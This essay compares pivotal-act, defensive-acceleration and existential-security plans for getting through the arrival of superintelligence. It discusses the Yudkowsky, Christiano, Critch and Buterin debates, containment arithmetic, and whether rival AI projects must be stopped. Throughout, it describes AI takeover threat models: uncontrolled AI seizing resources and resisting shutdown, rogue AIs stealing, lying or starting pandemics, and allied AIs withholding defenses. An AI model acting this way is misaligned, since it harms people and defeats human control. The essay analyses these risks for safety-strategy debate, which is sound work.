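# What pivotal-act, defense-first and existential-security plans for AI have in common

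## Three kinds of plan for surviving the arrival of superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and research. Some people who expect companies or governments to build it have published plans for getting humanity safely past its arrival, and three kinds of plan recur. In a pivotal act, one developer uses its AI to do something so large that nobody else's AI can threaten the world afterward. In defensive acceleration, many people build protective technology faster than others build the means of attack. The third kind, AI tools for existential security, would speed up particular uses of AI that help people foresee dangers, reach agreements and make AI itself safer.

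The pivotal act is openly a plan for stopping other people's AI projects. The two later plans look quite different. Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration in *My techno-optimism* (2023) partly because he saw too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up helpful applications, which anyone can start doing without permission. But a plan can leave out the pivotal act and still depend on other people's projects being stopped. If a company is about to build a superintelligence that nobody will be able to control, do better vaccines, safer software and better negotiating tools protect everyone else, or does somebody still have to stop that company?

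### The danger the plans address

All three plans address the risk of uncontrolled AI, meaning a system that its makers cannot correct or shut down and that pursues goals they did not intend. Buterin gives the usual argument for worrying about this, which is that a very capable system, whatever its goals, will achieve them better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. The Earth is full of resources, and humans might switch it off. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and the pivotal-act literature is based on the belief that this work is very hard and unlikely to be finished in time.

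Two more terms recur. The acute risk period starts when an AI is first able to cause a global catastrophe and ends when no AI can do so any longer. The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend against the attack. Buterin's favorite illustration is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade. He thinks this is a large part of why such a decentralized country has survived.

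### The pivotal act

Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment written in large part by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the standard definition of pivotal acts in its entry *Pivotal act*. They are "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" used to cover disasters too, so an AI that wiped out humanity would have counted as a pivotal event. That left researchers without a separate word for winning moves. By late 2021 they had narrowed the usage to good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one, and they now call the bad counterpart an existential catastrophe.

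The entry uses a card game to illustrate how drastic a change must be to count as pivotal. A dealer works through a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad, and stops at the first ace. A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but would not qualify, because the players would be in the same game as before. Slowing the deal by 1% would not qualify either.

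The term is "guarded", which means that people are asked not to stretch it. The temptation to stretch it might arise when a funder starts offering grants for AI safety and a researcher would like to write a manageable paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every link holds, the paper is only one small input among a great many, and if "pivotal" is stretched to include it, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to work on.

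One example that does count as "upsetting the gameboard" in the paper is an AI of limited scope that scans the brains of fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. This would not solve alignment, and the fifty might fail. But a single day outside would give them about 27 years to think, when they would otherwise have to rush to keep pace with everyone else. The example counts because the best strategy after that event is completely different from the best strategy before it.

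Uploading researchers does not in itself stop rivals, but Arbital lists it as a potential pivotal act, alongside a large enhancement of human intelligence and the prevention of all hostile superintelligences. It lists a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Stopping rivals is therefore one of several options under the official definition. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) uses the term more narrowly, to mean a large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with at least the general range of human mental abilities. Most of the later argument about pivotal acts concerns this narrower sense.

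His example is better known than the definition. People usually quote it as "melt all GPUs", a phrase he used in earlier discussions, though the wording in *AGI Ruin* is "burn all GPUs". GPUs are the chips used to train and run most large AI systems. In the example, an AI designs microscopic machines that spread across the world and destroy these chips.

Yudkowsky did not offer this as a plan, and he wrote that he would not want to do it, because the machines would have to operate in an enormously complicated open environment, which would make the AI directing them needlessly hard to align. He chose the example to show how much power is necessary, calling it a "mild overestimate" of what it would take to keep somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years. The overestimate matters because, if nothing weaker would do, burning the chips would be the right answer and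 he could not disown it. He also had a political reason for using a stand-in. He believed that every pivotal act anyone knew of lay outside the range of policies that respectable people will discuss, and a stand-in let him discuss the scale of the task without defending a particular act.

He also uses the example to test proposals for aligning AI, asking whether each could align a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs in the world. Many clever-sounding proposals fail, he says, because the system is too weak to do this or, if it is strong enough, is no longer easy to align.

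Where such an act fits into a longer plan is clearest from a fundraising post by MIRI (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit in Berkeley where Yudkowsky works. MIRI's staff reasoned backwards from a good long-run future:

1. Humanity needs a stable period in which to work out what a good future is, since people making irreversible choices in a hurry are likely to choose catastrophically.
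2. The stable period cannot begin until the acute risk period has ended.
3. Ending the acute risk period takes some new technology, and the likeliest way to get it soon enough is to have an AGI carry out a small set of science and engineering tasks.
4. That AGI should be aligned and should have no more capability than the job requires, because each extra capability makes alignment harder.
5. The project that builds it needs a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety.

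### Defensive acceleration

Buterin published his essay in late November 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for faster technological progress in nearly all areas. Buterin agreed with much of this. He thinks the benefits of technology are huge and that even a decade of delay does great harm. He disagreed about direction, because he thinks some technologies make the world safer much more reliably than others and doesn't trust that the profit motive will lead people to choose them.

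He calls his alternative d/acc, a play on "e/acc", a movement for speeding up technology in general. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. d/acc means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that help attackers. His examples include air filtering, rapid vaccines, early detection of epidemics, hardened operating systems, tools that let people live without depending on long international supply chains, and crowd-written notes that correct misleading posts on social media.

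Part of the appeal is that protection can replace coercion. The faster a country can make vaccines, the less it has to go after people for spreading disease. If the internet is secure, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy in pursuit of hackers. Buterin does not claim this works everywhere, and he admits that some technologies are hard to classify.

The idea behind d/acc is older than the name. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes differential technological development as the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and accelerate those that improve safety. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Buterin tells effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) that they can regard d/acc as a re-branding of their own idea, with more weight on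 liberal and democratic values. Like the older idea, his principle includes discouraging dangerous technologies, in his case those that favor offense, but nearly all of his examples are things to build.

Buterin discusses superintelligence in a separate part of the essay because he concedes that the defensive program he has laid out up to that point does not yet deal with it. There he considers the pivotal act, which he describes as a one-time action that leaves humans in charge of a world more favorable to defense. He does not object to that goal, but his main practical objection to the plan is that people do not seem to trust any specific institution with the power to carry it out. He finds it most promising to merge humans and AI gradually, starting with tools that keep a person involved at every step and moving on to direct connections between brains and computers.

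### Existential security

The philosopher Toby Ord popularized the term "existential security" in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. Existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the main passages, which show that keeping the risk low is harder than getting it low.

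Suppose humanity got existential risk down to 1% per century and held it there. On average it would last another 100 centuries, which Ord points out is only 5% of the time it has survived so far. Now suppose instead that the risk shrinks by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century, however many there are, is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%.

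The chance of survival levels off well above zero because the risks shrink over time and add up to only 10%. If the risk is constant, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero. A constant risk can be acceptable if it is tiny and the future is finite. The forum post gives the example of a risk of one in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

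Ord divides the work into preserving humanity's potential by getting through the immediate dangers, and protecting it by building lasting safeguards against later ones. He compares the two to fighting the latest fire and making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. He does not ask for zero risk, which he considers impossible.

Ord used "existential security" to describe a condition of the world. In March 2025, the research group Forethought applied the phrase to a set of AI applications that might help humanity reach that condition. Its central claim is that when AI is advancing quickly, a few months can determine whether a capability that reduces a risk arrives before or after the capability that creates it. For instance, safety techniques might keep up if AI automates safety research early enough relative to research that makes AI more powerful. People can therefore do a lot of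 good by preparing data, building benchmarks, persuading companies to set aside compute (the hardware and processing power used to train and run AI) and removing other causes of delay to useful applications. Forethought suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) compare the proposal with two related strategies. They present it as defensive acceleration specialized to AI, with the aim of existential security rather than the broad defense of society. They also present it as differential technological development without the restraint, which they leave out because they argue that speeding things up is easier and more cooperative than slowing other people down.

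### How the plans developed

The ideas overlap in time more than their reputations suggest. Bostrom's term dates from 2002, MIRI was writing about ending the acute risk period by 2017, and Ord's book followed in 2020. The most explicit case for stopping rivals came with the narrowing of "pivotal act" in late 2021 and *AGI Ruin* in 2022. The same year, the researcher Andrew Critch answered with the "pivotal process", in which many institutions bring about the same kind of change.

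In 2023 the two camps moved in different directions. Buterin published his essay in November. By then MIRI had changed its strategy, and since 2023 one of its objectives has been to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI (MIRI 2024). The startup world took up Buterin's idea under the name "def/acc", and 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, promoted a program for founders alongside its interview with him. Haig, in *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*, reported that Buterin's follow-up of January 5, 2025, also considered a temporary worldwide pause on AI hardware. Forethought's proposal came out two months later.

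### Four points of comparison

Anyone proposing such a plan has to decide who must act, how large a capability lead the actor needs, when the protection must be in place, and what happens to rivals who refuse to cooperate. A capability lead is how far one AI developer is ahead of its nearest rival, in months or in ability. A rival is any other company, state or group that could build a dangerous AI system.

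The pivotal act requires one project, or at most a few, to have enough of a lead to make its AI safe and then use it to stop competitors before they catch up, whether or not they agree. Defensive acceleration spreads the work across companies, governments and open-source developers. None of them needs a lead, but the defenses must be in place before the attacks come. In its 2023 form, it mostly leaves rivals alone. Anyone who can speed up a useful application can take part in Forethought's plan. It requires no lead over other developers, as long as the application arrives before the danger it addresses, and it relies on better forecasts and easier bargaining to bring reluctant rivals into an agreement.

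## The argument that other AI projects must be stopped

The usual case for a pivotal act goes quickly. An uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, so the world cannot let anyone build one, so somebody has to stop the people who try. Each step sounds like a restatement of the one before, but there are three separate claims here:

- (a) No uncontrolled superintelligence may cause a global catastrophe.
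- (b) Therefore nobody may build or run one.
- (c) Therefore somebody must halt those who refuse, against their will.

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts (a). The disagreements are about the two "therefores".

(a) alone does not imply (b). Nobody stops everyone who writes malicious software, but banks survive because they patch their systems, keep backups and recover from the attacks that get through. If defenders could deal with rogue superintelligences in the same way, people could go on building them and (a) would still hold.

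(c) does not follow from (b) either. Everyone might choose not to build a superintelligence, and they would have a selfish reason, since the builders would die along with everyone else. Others might want to build one but lack the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rely on voluntary agreement for most of the world. They want the United States and China to lead a halt, and they expect nearly all other countries to join, either because they come to understand the danger or in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. For countries that still refuse, they propose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting their AI work.

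(c) also leaves open who stops the other projects and how, so a person can accept it and still reject any pivotal act. A court order that shuts down a company's training run would satisfy (c), as would burning all the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky gave the most notorious version in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for governments to track every GPU sold and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalls learning as a child that all government rests on violence, and says he now sees an important distinction between two forms of it.

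In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) point out that a company whose AI has escaped its control may welcome help stopping it. They think the owner would object in two cases: if the owner wants the AI to take over, perhaps believing it would run the world better, or if the owner doesn't think the AI is a threat. The second case seems more likely.

### The missing premises

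Getting from (a) to (c) takes at least five more assumptions:

1. Many actors will be able to build a superintelligence.
2. Some of them will fail to control it.
3. One failure is enough for a global catastrophe.
4. Defenses cannot reliably contain an uncontrolled superintelligence once it is running.
5. Not everyone will abstain voluntarily.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead from (a) to (b), and assumption 5 leads from (b) to (c). People who argue for (c) also assume that halting the holdouts is possible and would not cause something just as bad. Scher and colleagues at least concede that their agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it would open fewer than the present course does.

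Arbital illustrates how assumptions 1 to 4 fit together by comparing AI research to drawing from a deck of cards, in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. Arbital argues that customer demand for voice assistants would not rule out superintelligence, because a voice assistant is only another card that isn't an ace. However many such cards are drawn, the aces remain in the deck and the drawing continues as long as research does. One way out is (b), which the analogy represents as a Joker, a card that permanently prevents anyone from drawing an ace. Arbital considers the Joker enormously significant, though not necessarily good.

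The deck makes (b) look unavoidable because a black ace always ends the game, which is what assumptions 3 and 4 amount to. Things change if defenders have some chance of containing a black ace, after which the dealing resumes. Arbital does not work this out, but the sum is short. Let r be the share of aces that are red and c the chance of containing a black one. With probability r the next ace is red and the players win. Otherwise it is black, and with probability c they contain it and are back where they started. Their overall chance of winning, P, is therefore

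P = r + (1 − r) × c × P, which gives P = r / (1 − (1 − r) × c).

With 10% red aces and no containment, the players win 10% of the time. If they can contain 90% of black aces, they win 53% of the time, and at 99% they win 92% of the time. Containing 99% is slightly better than Arbital's own example of a pivotal card, which turns a deck with 10% red aces into one with 90%, and it doesn't require removing any black aces. The calculation assumes that the deck is large and that a red ace ends the danger. It also shows how much the argument for (b) depends on c being low.

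### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The same argument can apply to any sufficiently destructive technology. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful), and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology once it has been drawn. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

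His main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which making an atomic bomb takes only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. The physicists who first noticed the easy method could try to keep it secret, but explaining to colleagues why they should stop publishing would itself spread the secret, and scientists elsewhere would discover the method on their own. Once it was widely known, the tiny fraction of several billion people who would want to destroy a city would be enough to destroy a great many cities.

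Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups who are about to do something highly illegal. Countries have no reliable way to solve coordination problems when their vital security is at stake. And people have a wide range of motives, with a few (the "apocalyptic residual") willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts more than ten years. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable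 to be at all confident that it is false.

The danger from an uncontrolled superintelligence does not depend on an apocalyptic residual, since well-meaning developers may build one. Bostrom's variation on the Manhattan Project is a closer match. The project's scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it would not. Bostrom supposes instead that the calculations had left a 1% chance of ending all life, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted everybody to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that a 1% risk would not deter Hitler, so they might well have gone ahead. This is assumption 5 in its most plausible form, because everyone involved would prefer a world in which nobody took the risk.

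Bostrom's general version has the same gap between (a) and (b). In his terms, a vulnerability closes when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. The world stays vulnerable permanently only if no such protection is possible and the dangerous knowledge is never lost. He adds that getting protective technology first does not by itself solve cases where destruction still has the advantage once all the relevant technology is mature.

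For those cases he turns to much stronger policing and global governance, and his example shows how intrusive (c) can get. In one scenario everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously send data for AI to analyze. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Preventing easy nukes would require something like this because the materials, such as glass and batteries, are everywhere, but preventing superintelligence might not. Scher and colleagues think a halt is practical to verify because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so inspectors can monitor the chips and leave most people alone. Cheaper training methods would weaken that advantage.

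### Which premises hold up

Within weeks of *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published the best-known reply to it, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He calls the whole notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided but accepts much of the reasoning that leads people to it, so it matters which of the five assumptions he rejects.

He does not dispute that many actors will be able to build dangerous AI. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimated that the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. But having many projects at a similar level also helps defenders. If a dozen projects are nearly level and one loses control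 of its AI, the other eleven have AIs that are about as strong.

It seems almost inevitable that some builders will fail to control their AI if each runs a separate risk. If ten builders each have an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 65%. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment may be very hard and that people could fail at it even if it turns out to be easy, but he disagrees about how much anyone can learn beforehand. He expects experiments on weaker systems to teach researchers a lot, and he expects AI that can greatly speed up AI research to speed up alignment research too.

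If that work produces an effective method that sacrifices little capability, the ten risks are no longer independent, because everyone can copy it. otto.barten and Martin suggest using AI to pass the best safety measures on to lagging labs and open-source projects. Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy notes in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) that the more capability a safe design sacrifices, the more people have to rely on government policy to prevent an unsafe one from arriving first.

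Christiano, known as the optimist in this exchange, partly accepts that one failure is enough. He thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere. But he doubts that the world will get there in a single step. Before any AI can build microscopic machines that overpower humanity, he expects other AIs either to have killed people in "more boring ways" or to have advanced human technology enormously. A superintelligence might well defeat the world of 2022, but he expects the world to be very different by the time anyone can build one.

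The two sides' real disagreement is about containment. Some readers of *AGI Ruin* have tried to specify when a defender would have to strike first. The attacker would need a weapon that beats every available defense, or one with which a small edge in intelligence outweighs a large edge in numbers and equipment. The weapon would also have to be cheap to build or easy to build in secret. Otherwise governments could find and ban it, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons, without acting against the AI. If no such weapon exists, many roughly aligned AIs could together hold off a single bad one, provided it is not too far ahead of them and they do not conspire with it.

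Defense is difficult because the attacker chooses the weapon. otto.barten and Martin call this the "single domain theorem": if the attacker can win in one domain, and that domain is sufficient for a takeover, the rest of the defense doesn't matter. Winning one domain isn't always sufficient. German submarines did terrible damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Few past weapons seem to have settled a whole war by themselves, though a superintelligence would have a wider choice of weapons than anyone before it, and each new generation of AI could add more.

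In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AIs would fail to protect people from bad ones in many scenarios. His reasons include an imbalance between offense and defense, but also that people might not trust the good AIs enough to let them act and that the good AIs might lack the resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this, which leaves him with extreme measures: forcibly preventing the creation of all AGIs, relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, or building a massive defense system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out any of these.

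A forum comment by Ra on another of Byrnes's posts lists things an out-of-control AGI could do that a good one could not: steal, lie, start wars and pandemics, and skip the work of getting different people to agree. otto.barten and Martin add that a defensive AI belongs to somebody who has to obey the law. An AI police force could act only after an offensive AI had broken a law, and only on its own state's territory. But defenders can openly use money, staff, public credibility and the help of the authorities, none of which a fugitive AI can count on.

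Christiano replies that no single act has to remove all of the risk. Aligned AIs can lower it by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and by consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Free energy presumably means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. A rogue AI that escaped today could find unpatched software flaws, jobs that nobody else can do as cheaply, and computers to rent. If aligned AIs had already patched the software, taken the jobs and rented the computers, the rogue AI would have to compete for resources.

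This seems right about some resources but doubtful about others. Large amounts of compute are scarce, and an AI that cannot get them will have trouble growing. But otto.barten and Martin object that law-abiding AIs can only occupy the legal part of the economy, so a rogue AI could still turn to theft, fraud and the dark web. They also suspect that an AI may need very few resources to take over. If a few stolen servers and a laboratory that doesn't vet its customers are enough, competition from law-abiding AIs will not stop it.

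Christiano's reply also depends on progress being gradual enough that no rogue gets far ahead of everyone else's AI, which Kosoy doubts. Christiano has modeled growth in AI capability x with an equation like dx/dt = a × x², in which growth speeds up smoothly and capability becomes infinite after a time 1/(a × x). Kosoy suggests that AI designed to improve itself would follow a second curve of the same kind, which starts lower and later overtakes the first. Capability is continuous where the curves cross, but its growth rate can jump. If a is ten times larger on the new curve, a world that seemed to have ten years left has one. Kosoy also dislikes the term "pivotal act" and prefers "AI defense system", which allows for many kinds of protection. But she still thinks that somebody has to build an aligned AI powerful enough to run such a system.

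Christiano is no more hopeful than Yudkowsky that everyone will voluntarily abstain from building powerful AI. He calls this a difficult policy problem that needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed. He doubts that people will agree about the danger before AI poses a meaningful existential risk every year. Demonstrations of the risk might help. He thinks the odds of restricting powerful computers through ordinary politics are low by historical standards but much better than the odds Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. Christiano is not against stopping people from building powerful AI, but he rejects the view that everything depends on it and that an AI lab should do it.

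### Trading stopping against defending

How much depends on it can be put roughly in numbers. Call it an attempt whenever an uncontrolled superintelligence starts running and tries to take over. Then

expected disasters per year = attempts per year × share of attempts that defense fails to contain.

If disasters occur independently at a steady rate of d per year, the chance of going ten years without one is about e^(−10d). The figures below are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

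| Attempts per year | Share contained | Expected disasters per year | Chance of ten safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.01 | about 90% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.01 | about 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | about 37% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.001 | about 99% |

A world with superb defenses where almost nobody is stopped from trying (the top row) is as safe as one with mediocre defenses and only one attempt every ten years (the row below). Stopping and defending can therefore substitute for each other, and neither (b) nor (c) has to hold without exception. A treaty that prevents nine out of ten attempts adds as much safety as defenses that let through a tenth as many. When attempts are common, containing 99% of them instead of 99.9% cuts the chance of a safe decade from 90% to 37%.

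Correlated failures may be the model's most serious omission. Three layers of defense that each miss one attempt in ten would together contain 99.9% of attempts, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, but only if the layers fail independently. If they share a flaw, so that whatever gets past one gets past all three, containment falls to 90%, and ten attempts a year would lead to an average of one disaster a year.

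AI defenses might share flaws of this kind. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, raises the problem in reply to Buterin's criticism of AI 2027, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over. Buterin relied on defensive technologies to keep the AIs from killing everyone. But in the scenario, all of those technologies would come from AIs, and the best AIs would be allied with one another. If a defense would hinder them, they could fail to produce it.

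Attempts are also unlikely to stay at ten a year. If they doubled every year and containment still stopped 99.9% of them, there would be more than 10,000 attempts over the decade and about ten expected disasters, with about a one in 28,000 chance of having none. To keep the risk at 0.01 a year, defenders would have to halve their failure rate every year, and by the tenth year they could let through only about two attempts in a million. Even if attempts stayed at ten a year, a risk of 0.01 a year would leave only a 37% chance of surviving a century.

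Attempts also differ in how dangerous they are. A halt would mostly stop the companies that obey the law, which may be the most careful ones. If the projects that evade the halt are more reckless or better hidden, stopping nine attempts in ten removes less than nine-tenths of the danger. Defenders would also get less practice against weak attempts before facing a strong one.

Bostrom gives another reason not to rely on partial stopping. In the formula, halving the attempts halves the expected disasters. But for technologies like easy nukes, he thinks halving the number of people who want to use them might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization, and the plausible answers span several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of people reduces it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the plausible answers span three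 orders, this would prevent devastation in only 10% of cases, and if they span six, in only 5%. The table shows the same pattern at the bad end, where cutting the expected disasters in a decade from fifty to twenty-five achieves almost nothing.

### Pivotal acts that stop nobody

Uploading researchers and enhancing human intelligence are both on Arbital's list of pivotal acts, though neither directly stops rivals. Stopping rivals directly is therefore not the only way to change the odds this much. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* requires any alternative to aligned AI to be easier or safer than the easiest useful form of alignment, and to open "a clear path to victory". Its list of events that might lead to a good future includes both augmented humans who can and want to solve alignment, and an AI that prevents others from building unfriendly ones.

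If a rival is three months away, uploaded researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would have nearly 2,500 years to think. They would have less time for experiments, because thinking faster does not make the hardware train an AI any faster. Even so, they might need others to hold off for only a few weeks.

But solving alignment does not ensure that anyone uses the solution. The researchers could publish it and hope that every other project adopts it. They could also use it to build a good superintelligence first, which would then have to protect people from any later bad one, either by containing it or by preventing anyone from building it. The upload itself does not stop anyone from building a bad superintelligence, so the choice between defending against one and preventing it remains after the researchers finish.

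Enhancing human intelligence is much slower, so this plan needs more time from the start. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* accepted that dramatic enhancement was possible but could not see where the time would come from. The commenter could barely see a route to a ban on AGI, let alone one thorough enough to keep reckless builders from succeeding within the next decade or two. Yudkowsky favors enhancement, but alongside a global shutdown of AGI research. In a reply under Kosoy's review, he summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", where backing off means the shutdown. He thinks finding a solution is still impossibly hard for people as they are now, even with the help of weaker, safer systems.

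There is one way such an act could succeed without stopping other AI projects. Before anyone built an uncontrolled superintelligence, the uploaded or enhanced researchers might find an alignment method so easy to adopt that no builder had a reason to refuse it. That would make careless builders safe, but it wouldn't stop an owner who wanted the AI to take over.

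## Who has to act: one decisive actor or many

Early writing on pivotal acts usually gave the job of stopping certain AI projects to whichever developer first built a safe AGI. In two posts in 2022, Andrew Critch argued that AI labs should not be the ones to do it, and that many institutions could achieve the same result together.

### What makes an actor decisive

An actor is decisive over an outcome if its choice determines whether the outcome happens, whatever anyone else does. For example, a lab would be decisive over whether other AI projects continue if it could destroy every GPU in the world and keep anyone from making more. If it could destroy the existing GPUs but not prevent new production, it would only delay those projects.

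Being first does not by itself make an actor decisive. The United States built the first atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. A coalition can be decisive even if none of its members is. An actor with a veto can block an outcome but cannot bring it about alone. For example, any permanent member of the UN Security Council can stop a resolution but needs votes from other countries to pass one. The signers in the hardware pause that Buterin later considered would also hold vetoes, because the chips would need their approval to keep running.

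The word "pivotal" can mislead because an actor can be pivotal without being decisive. In a five-to-four vote, each of the five voters in the majority is pivotal, since the result would have been different without them, but none is decisive, since each needed the other four. A pivotal act in Yudkowsky's narrower sense, where one lab stops all the others, requires a decisive actor.

The AI safety literature has a stronger term for this kind of power. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". The page adds that this depends on the situation, since a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Controlling AI development may take nearly as much power as dominating the world. Governments would treat a company that had burned their chips as an enemy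 and start rebuilding. The company would have to withstand their armies, persuade the governments to accept what it had done, or enforce the ban with something they could not find or remove. A company that could do any of these could probably get its way on many other things too.

### Critch's case against planning to act alone

Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) is about a lab that plans to use safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counts some methods that injure nobody as force, such as hacking into competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with generated campaigns to get them closed legally, or threatening to do such things unless they shut down. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously recommended such a plan.

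Much of the harm he predicts would come years before the lab had an AI able to do any of this. Employees leave and talk, so rivals would learn of the plan. They would fear for their property and their safety, because a raid on their hardware could go wrong and hurt people. They would also conclude that whoever builds AGI first will control the future, and would take more risks to get there, which adds to the danger the lab hopes to end.

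The plan would also be bad for the lab itself, which would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. As the staff grew and fewer of them knew each other, a new employee's ordinary doubts could start to look like disloyalty. In his second post, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to worry that employees willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might walk out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their own employer. If the lab did get a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves or shut the lab down.

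Critch gives no cases to support these predictions. The argument about racing seems the strongest, since it requires only that rivals believe the plan is real. It is harder to say how much the plan would add to racing, because labs already have commercial reasons to race.

One commenter on the second post thought a lab's present attitude toward acting alone would hardly affect how hard its rivals raced. A lab with an aligned AGI could ask it whether to act alone, and the AGI would talk an eager lab out of a mistake or a reluctant one into a necessary act. The commenter expected rivals to foresee this. But the argument only works if rivals trust that the AGI will be aligned and that the lab will listen to it, and they would be worried about both.

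Critch accepts more of the case for stopping other AGI projects than his reputation as a critic suggests. He agrees that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction. He asks for a small change to the usual argument, which is to say "the world allows" other projects to continue instead of saying the leading group allows it. He wants humanity to develop devices that can destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing one unsafely. He objects only to AGI labs planning to build these devices.

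He would rather have the labs recruit outsiders. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential people who did not believe they were possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation. Skeptics replied by pointing to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. In 2022 there were plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulating it, but the world had still not banned it. AI would be harder to ban, since far more money depends on it. A year later, one of these skeptics conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, though they had not banned it.

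A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thought the real disagreement was over whether the UN or some other global body can be brought to act. In the commenter's view, people who believe it can have no need for a pivotal act. It doesn't help to tell everyone else that stopping dangerous AI is the UN's job, because "humanity should do X" isn't a plan.

Another commenter described a tradeoff between technical and political skill. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and someone who already ruled the world would need no technical skill. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. This tradeoff describes the choice better than a contrast between a lone lab and all of humanity. A lab backed by a major government would not need as powerful an AI as a lab with no allies,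 and a less powerful AI is easier to align.

### The AI immune system

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch described how a change as large as a pivotal act might come from many actors. In his example, the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of non-nuclear emitters also uses electromagnetic pulses, which disable electronics, to physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch calls this an "AI immune system". He admits that it needs many more details, and asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would make the world safe.

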